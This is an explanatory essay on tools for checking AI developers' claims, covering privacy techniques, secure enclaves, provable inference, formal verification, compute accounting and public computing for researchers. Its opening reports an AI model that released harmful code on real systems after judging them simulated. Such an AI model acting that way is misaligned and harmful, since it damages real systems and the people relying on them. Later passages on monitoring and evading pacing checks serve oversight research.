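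Interpretability can already help explain an incident. When Claude Mythos 5 released harmful code on real systems, it mattered whether the model's internal activity matched its written conclusion that the systems were simulated. Checking this requires access to the model's internals. Ayonrinde and Lindsey published their code and lenses, so anyone can try the method on an open model, but for Claude, outsiders have to rely on Anthropic or an auditor with unusual access.

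### Learning from data without seeing it

Privacy claims are easier to make precise. Brundage and colleagues distinguish three dangers: someone could see the raw data, extract it from the finished model, or steal the model.

Federated learning trains a model without collecting the training data in one place. To build a keyboard that predicts the next word, for example, each phone trains a copy of the model on its owner's messages and sends only the changes to the model to a central server, which combines them. The messages stay on the phone, but the trained model may still have memorised a phrase or a card number that a determined user could extract.

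Differential privacy addresses this second danger by adding a measured amount of random noise. A survey asking whether people have cheated on their taxes, for example, can add noise with coin flips. Each person privately flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and say yes for heads and no for tails.

If 30% have cheated, yes answers from the truthful half of the sample make up 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% of all answers, and those from the random half make up 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, for a total of 40%. Since the researchers know that 25 points come from the coins, they can subtract them and double the rest to get 2 × (40% − 25%) = 30%. A yes answer doesn't prove that someone cheated, because it may have come from the coin.

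The protection is incomplete. A cheat says yes 75% of the time and an honest taxpayer 25% of the time, so a yes is three times as likely from a cheat. Someone who knew only the 30% figure should now put the chance that a person who said yes has cheated at 56%. Differential privacy limits this ratio to e^ε, so here ε is about 1.1. Repeated questions weaken the protection. If researchers ask the same person five times, with new coins each time, and hear yes every time, the ratio grows to 3⁵ = 243 and the chance that the person cheated rises to 99%. The researchers also need about 4.6 times as many people to match the precision of a direct survey in which everyone tells the truth.

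A company's claim to use differential privacy therefore means little unless the company states its ε and how often it draws on the same data. At an ε of 10, including one person's data could make a given result about 22,000 times more likely. Brundage and colleagues add that the public may misunderstand even an accurate claim. Differential privacy hides whether a particular person's data was in the set, but it does not stop people from drawing conclusions about that person. If a study shows that smokers often get a certain disease, an insurer learns something about every smoker, including those who took no part.

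Encrypted computation can protect both the data and the model. In one form, several parties calculate a result together without revealing their inputs to each other. For example, three hospitals could find their total number of patients with a disease if each split its own number into three random parts, such as 50 = 210 − 90 − 70, kept one and gave one to each of the other hospitals. Each hospital then adds up the parts it holds and announces the sum, and the three sums add up to the total. Running a neural network this way is slow because it takes a very large number of such steps and a lot of communication between the parties. It could be valuable for audits, because an auditor could test a secret model without receiving a copy and the company would not see the auditor's questions.

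### Chips that vouch for their software

A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer where a program can run out of reach of the rest of the machine. Even someone who controls the machine should not be able to read the data inside or change the program. iPhones keep the data for face recognition in one. Remote attestation lets people elsewhere check what is running. It usually works like this:

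1. A user's device sends the server a new random number.
2. The chip calculates a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
3. It signs the fingerprint and the number with a secret key stored in the hardware.
4. The device checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it expects.

The random number stops the server from replaying an old answer. Google's Project Oak, which Brundage and colleagues describe, combined this with rules attached to the data. One enclave would pass data to another only after checking that the second would obey the rules. Anybody could read the open-source code and confirm that it did what Google said. The rules themselves could still be bad, and some, such as a ban on commercial use, could not be checked mathematically.

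Enclaves existed in ordinary processors in 2020, and researchers had trained small models in them. In one test the report cites, a CPU enclave took 12.9 minutes for each pass through the training data, about 5% longer than the 12.3 minutes it took without protection. Accuracy was 90.8% instead of 92.4%, so the model made about a fifth more mistakes.

Specialised AI chips had no such protection. A manufacturer would have had to pay for new security features with each design, and a small batch or a quickly replaced design would have left few chips to spread the cost over. Many makers of AI chips were also much smaller than Intel or Nvidia, and some layouts might have needed an entirely different kind of protection. Brundage and colleagues thought a guarantee that a model would never leave a particular chip was an especially promising feature.

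Nvidia's data-centre chips now have a confidential mode that works with protected virtual machines on ordinary processors. Customers can rent such machines, and Google Cloud publishes instructions for setting one up. Researchers disagree about how much this setup slows computation. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) both cover the H100 chip. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports tests on the H200, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports tests on the newer B200.

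| Source | Chip | Output lost in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | 4–8% |
| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* | H100 | 17.7% for one model, 21.1% for another |
| *EnclaveX* | H200 | 35–63% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | 1–3% with careful settings, 30–40% with standard software |

Much of the difference probably comes from the set-up. The chip does its arithmetic as fast as before, but data takes longer to move in and out because the system has to encrypt it and make extra copies. Asad and Grunseid find that this delay matters less when the chip handles many requests together. They work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from a low figure, but their explanation fits the other results. If they are right, the slowdown is no longer a good reason for a large provider to refuse.

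Anyone relying on an enclave still has to trust the chip's engineering and its maker, which holds the keys. Researchers had broken some enclaves by 2020. A user may accept this risk for a private conversation, but a government is unlikely to rely on a rival country's chips to check a treaty. Attestation shows only that a particular program is running, so someone has to examine that program.

### Proving which model answered

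In the earlier example of a medical chatbot, a company tested one version and released another. Attestation could expose this if the fingerprint covered the model. Cryptographers are working on a method that doesn't require trusting the chip. The provider publishes a commitment, a kind of sealed fingerprint of the model's weights that it cannot change. With each reply, the provider sends a proof that the committed model produced that reply, which can be done without revealing the weights.

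Until recently this took too much computing time to be practical for large models. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) report that existing systems needed hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters, and they propose a lighter check based on sampling. Srinivasan, Youell and Zhang (2026) present DeepProve, which they call the first efficient system to verify the whole process of producing a reply. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, built with researchers at several universities and companies.

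*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a test of FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, thousands of times the size of the text, and a checker needs about 17 seconds to verify it. The provider spends about 39 minutes preparing the model once, which covers roughly 16 million requests. Generating the proofs takes about 72 times as much work per chip as generating the replies, and 94 times at the heaviest load.

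No company will pay that for every reply, but proving a sample may be enough. If customers picked one reply in 1,000 at random, after the provider had sent them all, proving those would add about 7% to the computing bill. A provider that secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of its replies would have less than one chance in 20,000 of passing 1,000 such checks.

Anthropic suggests these proofs could help check whether companies are keeping to limits on the pace of AI development. They would be only a small part of such checks. A company that had promised to pause could prove that every public reply came from its old model while it trained a much stronger one in private. Detecting that training would require some account of how the company used the rest of its chips.

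### What mathematicians can prove about AI

FlashProve is also an example of formal verification. The team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that an honest provider can always produce a valid proof and that a dishonest one has practically no chance of faking one. But Pogorelec notes that the system has three versions (the paper, the Lean version and the working code), and Anthropic does not promise that they match exactly, so people still have to compare them.

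In 2020, Brundage and colleagues judged formal verification immature for neural networks, but they were more hopeful about verifying the ordinary software around a network. Researchers had examined the code of YOLO, a popular program for recognising objects in images, and found many mistakes, one of which could have loaded wrong but plausible weights, leaving the system running but performing badly. However, much AI software is written in Python, which is notoriously difficult to verify.

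AI has since greatly reduced the work needed to prove things about software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Google's OSS-Fuzz project already tested these libraries by feeding them huge numbers of unusual inputs. Anthropic and the company Theorem turned those tests into mathematical statements, so that a proof covers every allowed input, not only those tested. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) adds that the proofs run to about 180 million lines, or roughly 33 lines for each machine instruction in a typical program. They rule out memory errors for any input of up to 64 megabytes. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed, including a security flaw in libexpat,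 a widely used library for reading files.

These proofs apply to programs compiled for RISC-V processors and do not automatically cover the same library on an Intel or Arm machine. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that a proof shows only that a description of the program meets the requirements somebody wrote down. They work for a verification company, so they have an interest in saying that customers still need experts. But the example of a library supports them, because a program can be free of memory errors and still give the wrong answer.

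Developers can therefore prove much more about the code around a model than about the model's behavior. A company could now plausibly prove that the software running its medical chatbot has no memory errors, and that a particular set of weights produced a particular reply. Making proofs easier to produce does not help it show that the reply is safe, because dangerous advice still has no mathematical definition.

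### A known program can still be unsafe

With all these tools, the company could show a patient that its staff cannot read the conversation, that the data will go only where the rules allow, and that the chatbot is the version an auditor tested. But all three claims could be true of a chatbot that recommends a fatal dose. Evidence of its safety would still have to come mainly from tests and its record in use, and to a limited extent from interpretability, the only one of these tools that examines what the model has learned.

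Strong privacy can make a model less safe, because a company that cannot read conversations will find it harder to notice misuse. The company could run an automatic monitor inside the enclave and let users verify that it reports only certain kinds of request. Users could then check the privacy promise themselves, but they would still depend on the company or a regulator to choose what the monitor looks for.

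## Who has the computing power to check a developer's claims?

Secure chips and cryptographic proofs can show what one server ran, but not what a company did with the rest of its computers. In the last two mechanisms of the 2020 report, Brundage and colleagues proposed that developers count their computing power accurately enough for others to check, and that governments give university researchers enough of it to test developers' claims.

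### Why the counts did not match

By 2020 many AI papers stated how much compute they had used, but readers could seldom compare the figures because there was no standard way to count. Brundage and colleagues name three complications:

- **Mixed precision.** A chip can handle numbers written in 8, 16, 32 or 64 bits, and it does more operations per second on the shorter ones. Developers switch between formats within a single run, so one total can combine operations of very different sizes.
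- **Varied hardware.** A project may use several kinds of chip, each with its own speeds.
- **Reused models.** A developer that starts from a finished model may or may not count the compute that went into it.

They cite OpenAI's project to play the video game Dota 2 as an example. OpenAI trained its system for ten months, changing the design several times without restarting training, and estimated that this took about 770 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a whole day. It then trained a new system from scratch using the final design, which took two months and about 150 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI could truthfully have reported either figure. The larger one is closer to the computing power the whole project used, and the smaller one to what a rival would need if it already knew the right design.

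The same ambiguity misled many people in January 2025, when much of the press coverage treated about $5.6 million as the cost of DeepSeek's whole V3 project. DeepSeek had written that this figure covered the chip time for the final training run and left out earlier research and experiments.

The 2020 report recommended that at least one lab account for the computing power used in a single project in as much detail as it could, and then say whether other labs could do the same. It limited the request to one project because detailed accounting costs money, the results might make sense only to experts, and companies would have to weigh openness against commercial secrecy. Brundage and colleagues were cautiously hopeful about a common accounting method because more and more computing takes place in a few very large data centres, so a few companies could apply it to much of the field.

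### What an auditor could do with a count

An auditor might notice that a company had more computing power than it reported using on the audited project, and ask what the rest was doing. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each capable of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and runs them for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 40% of their top speed. They perform

10,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 × 10⁶ × 0.4 ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ operations.

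If the developer reports 3 × 10²⁵, half of the computing is unexplained. The company may have secretly trained a second model, but more ordinary explanations are also possible.

| Possible explanation | What the auditor would check |
|---|---|
| The chips reach 2 × 10¹⁵ only with 8-bit numbers, and the company used 16-bit numbers, which run at half the speed | The number format recorded in the training logs |
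| The chips ran at 20% of top speed, not 40% | Records of how busy they were |
| The company counted only the final run | Logs of earlier experiments |
| Half the chips were answering customers' requests | Server logs |
| The company trained another model | Whatever remains after the other checks |

Either of the first two explanations would account for the whole gap, so a gap is only a reason to ask questions. A matching total is not conclusive either, because the company may have chips that the auditor does not know about. Electricity bills and invoices for rented cloud computing are useful because someone other than the company produces them.

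*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) extends this kind of accounting from one project to a whole company. It proposes a way to check that a developer has moved computing power away from making its models more capable. Each company would log every job, with the chips it used, who started it, and the model and data involved. The company would convert hours on different chips into a common unit, sort the jobs into categories, and publish each category's share of the total, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the figures. In the paper's example, a company that is not pacing itself uses 66% of its compute to improve capabilities and 19% to serve customers in ways that do not feed back into training. With pacing, the capabilities share falls to 20%.

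Dean and Larsen argue that a company determined to cheat could defeat this basic version by using computers outside the log or labeling capabilities research as something else. The auditor also cannot read jobs for customers who pay for a service that keeps no record of their conversations. Dean and Larsen think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under heavy pressure to cheat.

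That may still be too much. If the 6% is a share of all the company's compute, a developer with a million of the chips in the example could hide the work of 60,000 of them. In 90 days, those chips would perform almost 4 × 10²⁶ operations, which is more than Anthropic says it used for most of the models it released in 2026. Compute accounting could therefore show that a company had broadly changed its priorities, but might not rule out one secret training run.

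### OpenAI's figures before and after GPT-4

Around the time of the 2020 report, OpenAI was unusually open about compute. In May 2020 its researchers Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown reported that training a neural network to the same standard on a well-known image recognition test took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, with the requirement halving about every 16 months. The GPT-3 paper, published the same month, put the model's training run at about 3 × 10²³ operations, which let outsiders compare it with other models and estimate its cost.

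In March 2023 OpenAI published a technical report on GPT-4 that gave no details of the training compute, hardware, model size or data, citing competition and safety. Both reasons have some force, since a rival could use the figures to plan its own model. But the decision departed from the practice OpenAI's staff had recommended three years earlier, and it made GPT-4 harder to check. Outsiders had to estimate the training compute, commonly at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

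In November 2026 OpenAI published a different measure, the "pretraining loss" of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. He thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more. This is a real change, because in 2023 OpenAI had given competition as a reason for withholding information, but outsiders still don't have the compute figures.

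### Laws written in operations

Governments used compute to set regulatory thresholds anyway, because it is a single number that a developer can forecast before training starts, and for years it was a fair guide to what a model could do. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its developer must then meet extra duties on testing and incident reporting. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in 2025.

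California's SB 53 also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The National Law Review explains that anyone who has trained a model above that threshold, or begun to, is a "frontier developer", and that developers with yearly revenues above $500 million have the heaviest duties. New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws too, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

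Applying a threshold requires a rule for counting computing power. In 2025 the European Commission published guidelines that let developers use either the calculation in the auditor's example (chips × time × top speed × share of top speed achieved) or one based on the model's design, if the estimate is accurate to within about 30%. This standard is looser than Brundage and colleagues had in mind, but it gives every developer a similar way to count.

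Compute thresholds also miss some risky models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that DeepSeek's latest models fell below California's threshold, although US government tests found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Better algorithms may also let developers build more dangerous models below the threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every 16 months, as Hernandez and Brown's 2020 figures suggest, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2023 would take about 2 × 10²⁵ three years later, while the legal threshold stays the same.

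### Most Claude models were under the line

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 2026) disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many had taken considerably fewer. The disclosure showed outsiders how far off their estimates of training compute could be.

Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the LessWrong forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), explained how he had overestimated the computing power used to train Anthropic's Opus 4 models. He had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 8-bit numbers. He now suspects that Anthropic used 16-bit numbers, that its chips run less efficiently than he had assumed, and that it trained on less text for a model of that size. He has halved his estimate of the chip time, from 50,000 chips' worth to about 25,000. The 2020 report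 called for developers to record these details, among others, and outsiders can only guess them.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* makes the opposite error, stating that no current model meets the 10²⁶ threshold, which it places several orders of magnitude above current training runs. Kaplan's word "most" implies that some Claude models exceed the threshold. Two careful readers of public information could therefore disagree about whether the same company meets it.

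Kaplan's statement is verifiable in the 2020 sense, since Anthropic's training logs could prove it false. But only someone with access to those logs can check it, and Anthropic did not give figures for individual models. Anthropic also has a stake in the claim, because SB 53 requires a developer to publish a safety report when it releases a new frontier model. On a plain reading, that duty does not cover a Claude model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, however capable it is. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, but another company might not.

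### Is compute still a useful yardstick?

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he thinks training compute is no longer a sufficient indicator of what a model can do. If so, a regulator who knew exactly how many operations were used to train a model would still know little about its danger.

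Pachocki wants developers to use pretraining loss instead of a count of operations. Companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and would not cross one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss has the advantage of reflecting better algorithms as well as more compute. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the previous years. A count of operations might have missed much of that change.

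Loss is also an incomplete measure because it does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error at tasks such as writing code. Radar Digital reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored much lower, 137 against 149. A limit on loss alone would give companies a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could make models harder to align. OpenAI and Anthropic also measure loss on different text, so their figures are not comparable. The 2020 report described the same problem for compute.

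Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including a finished model's abilities, how well it can evade monitoring, and the share of work on new models that AI does. Independent evaluators inside the company would help check these measures. They are harder to write into law than a threshold of 10²⁶, but they are closer to what the public wants to know.

Compute may still be useful as a first filter for finding the companies with enough resources to build the most capable models, which regulators can then examine more closely. The European Commission can already allow for mistakes by designating a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold. California's Department of Technology must report every year from 2027 on whether the state's definitions need updating.

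The difficulty is greater for agreements that rely on monitoring large computer clusters. In the LessWrong thread, backslashN worries that if frontier models need less than 10²⁶ operations, smaller clusters that nobody monitors could soon produce dangerous ones. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. He guesses that Claude Fable 5, a more capable model than the Opus 4 series, took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that even with this year's better methods a developer would need about 10²⁶ to match it. These are forum comments built on guesses, but the disagreement matters because a treaty that counts chips, as the 2020 report suggested, could still fail if the compute needed to train a dangerous model keeps shrinking.

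### Computing power for universities

University researchers, like regulators and auditors, might check a developer's claims. They usually have no financial interest in the answer, but in 2020 they had far less computing power than industry, and many were leaving for companies that had more. In 2018 Clark, a member of OpenAI's policy staff, told Congress that companies were hiring people away from universities, and asked for more funded PhD places. The 2020 report asked governments to pay for computing power as well, and gave four ways researchers could use it to check claims.

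| Use | How it would help |
|---|---|
| Build open alternatives to commercial systems | Anyone could study a model of a similar kind without the company's permission |
| Scrutinise commercial models | Researchers could run a copy themselves and find problems that remote testing misses, even if the model is too large for one computer |
| Use AI to test AI | Automated tests could search for hidden failures and biases, which takes more computing as models grow |
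| Repeat training runs | Researchers could confirm or refute what a company says about the compute a system needs |

Google, Amazon and Microsoft already gave academics some free computing. Brundage and colleagues did not consider this a reliable solution, because such programmes depend on how well the company's business is doing. A researcher who relies on a company's free computing may also hesitate to embarrass it. The report suggested that governments could negotiate bulk discounts or build their own computers, and warned against depending too much on one supplier. It left the questions of how much computing to provide, and on what terms, to later research.

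### What governments have built

Several governments have since funded computing power for researchers. In the United States, a task force proposed a National AI Research Resource in January 2023, at a cost of $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation (NSF) started a pilot a year later with help from other agencies and companies. In September 2026 it created the resource's operations centre, which the University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin will run (Jamison, 2026, *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*). The centre is meant to expand researchers' access to computing power (Kelley, 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*). A separate NSF programme will begin with ten regional hubs (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*).

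California is planning a public cluster called CalCompute. The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53, a state law, set up a consortium to design it, with a proposal due by 1 January 2027. Britain announced £300 million for an AI Research Resource in 2023, and some of that money paid for the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. Canada set aside C$2 billion for AI computing in 2024, for businesses as well as researchers. The EU shared the cost of JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany that opened in 2025, and is setting up "AI factories" around such machines.

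A frontier training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 35 million chip-hours on the chips in the auditor's example with 8-bit numbers, and twice that with 16-bit numbers. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost between $70 million and $140 million, so the whole NSF hub programme would pay for about one. Anthropic now spends roughly as much on computing every day as one such run would cost. Its bill for compute and infrastructure was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

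| Public scheme | Amount | Days of Anthropic's compute spending |
|---|---|---|
| US regional hubs (2026) | $100 million | 1 |
| UK AI Research Resource (2023) | £300 million | 3 to 4 |
| JUPITER, Germany and the EU (2025) | About €500 million | 5 |
| Canadian AI computing strategy (2024) | C$2 billion | 13 |
| US National AI Research Resource, as proposed (2023) | $2.6 billion over six years | 24 |

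The conversions are rough, and the public money also covers things like buildings and staff over several years. Still, universities could afford a few large runs, though they cannot match a frontier company's total research, most of which consists of experiments, failed attempts and serving customers. JUPITER has about 24,000 chips of roughly the speed in the example, so a team that had all of it for 90 days could perform between 7 × 10²⁵ and 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. If Kaplan is right, that is enough for a run as large as those behind most of the 2026 Claude models. In practice, hundreds of teams share the machine, and none is likely to get all of it for three months.

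Most of this computing is also meant for purposes other than checking developers' claims. NSF says its hubs will speed up scientific discovery that uses AI, and the British, Canadian and European schemes are partly meant to help domestic companies. Britain comes closest to the 2020 recommendation, because its AI Security Institute has priority access to some of the country's public computing.

### Would more computing help?

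Many researchers would say that the main obstacle is access to models and data, not computing power. Even with ten thousand free chips, a university could not examine Claude or GPT-6 directly unless the companies shared the weights. It also could not repeat Anthropic's training, because the algorithms that Kaplan credits for most of the progress are secret. The 2020 report partly acknowledges this, noting that researchers can test a model remotely without much computing power of their own.

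Computing power is an obstacle to checking some claims but not others. Showing that a chatbot gives dangerous advice less than once in 100,000 times takes 300,000 safe answers, which would cost under $300 at 500 tokens each and the 2025 price of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models. Testing an AI agent is far more expensive. If each attempt at a task uses 10 million tokens, 1,000 tasks with ten attempts each would cost about $186,000, which few university teams can afford. Anyone can download the weights of open models such as DeepSeek's, but running and probing a very large model takes a lot of hardware. Outside researchers therefore need both access and computing power, and a government that pays only for chips will mostly improve scrutiny of open models. NSF has recognised part of the problem and is spending $83 million on research data infrastructure.

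Replication could also spread dangerous abilities. An open copy of a commercial model is useful to critics, but criminals can use it too, and nobody can recall it. The 2020 report's discussion of academic computing does not address this risk, although the 2019 paper acknowledged that some systems are too risky to share. Researchers could avoid most of the danger by repeating a training run inside a secure facility and publishing the results but not the weights, or by waiting until comparable models are already public. A government that owns the computers can require either precaution and monitor what people run, which makes it harder to build something in secret.

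Brundage and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that public money has other uses. The choice between those uses has since become harder. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the White House announced this pledge while total federal research funding was due to fall in 2027. Scientists who lose grants may reasonably question why chips should take priority.

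One reply is that checking needs only a small part of such a budget. The $186,000 test above would cost less than a 25,000th of the $5 billion, so a modest testing fund could support many teams. Developers could also pay. A 0.1% levy on Anthropic's current compute spending alone would raise about $40 million a year, or two-fifths of the NSF hub programme. A public body could collect the money and choose the researchers, so that the company didn't pick who checked its claims.
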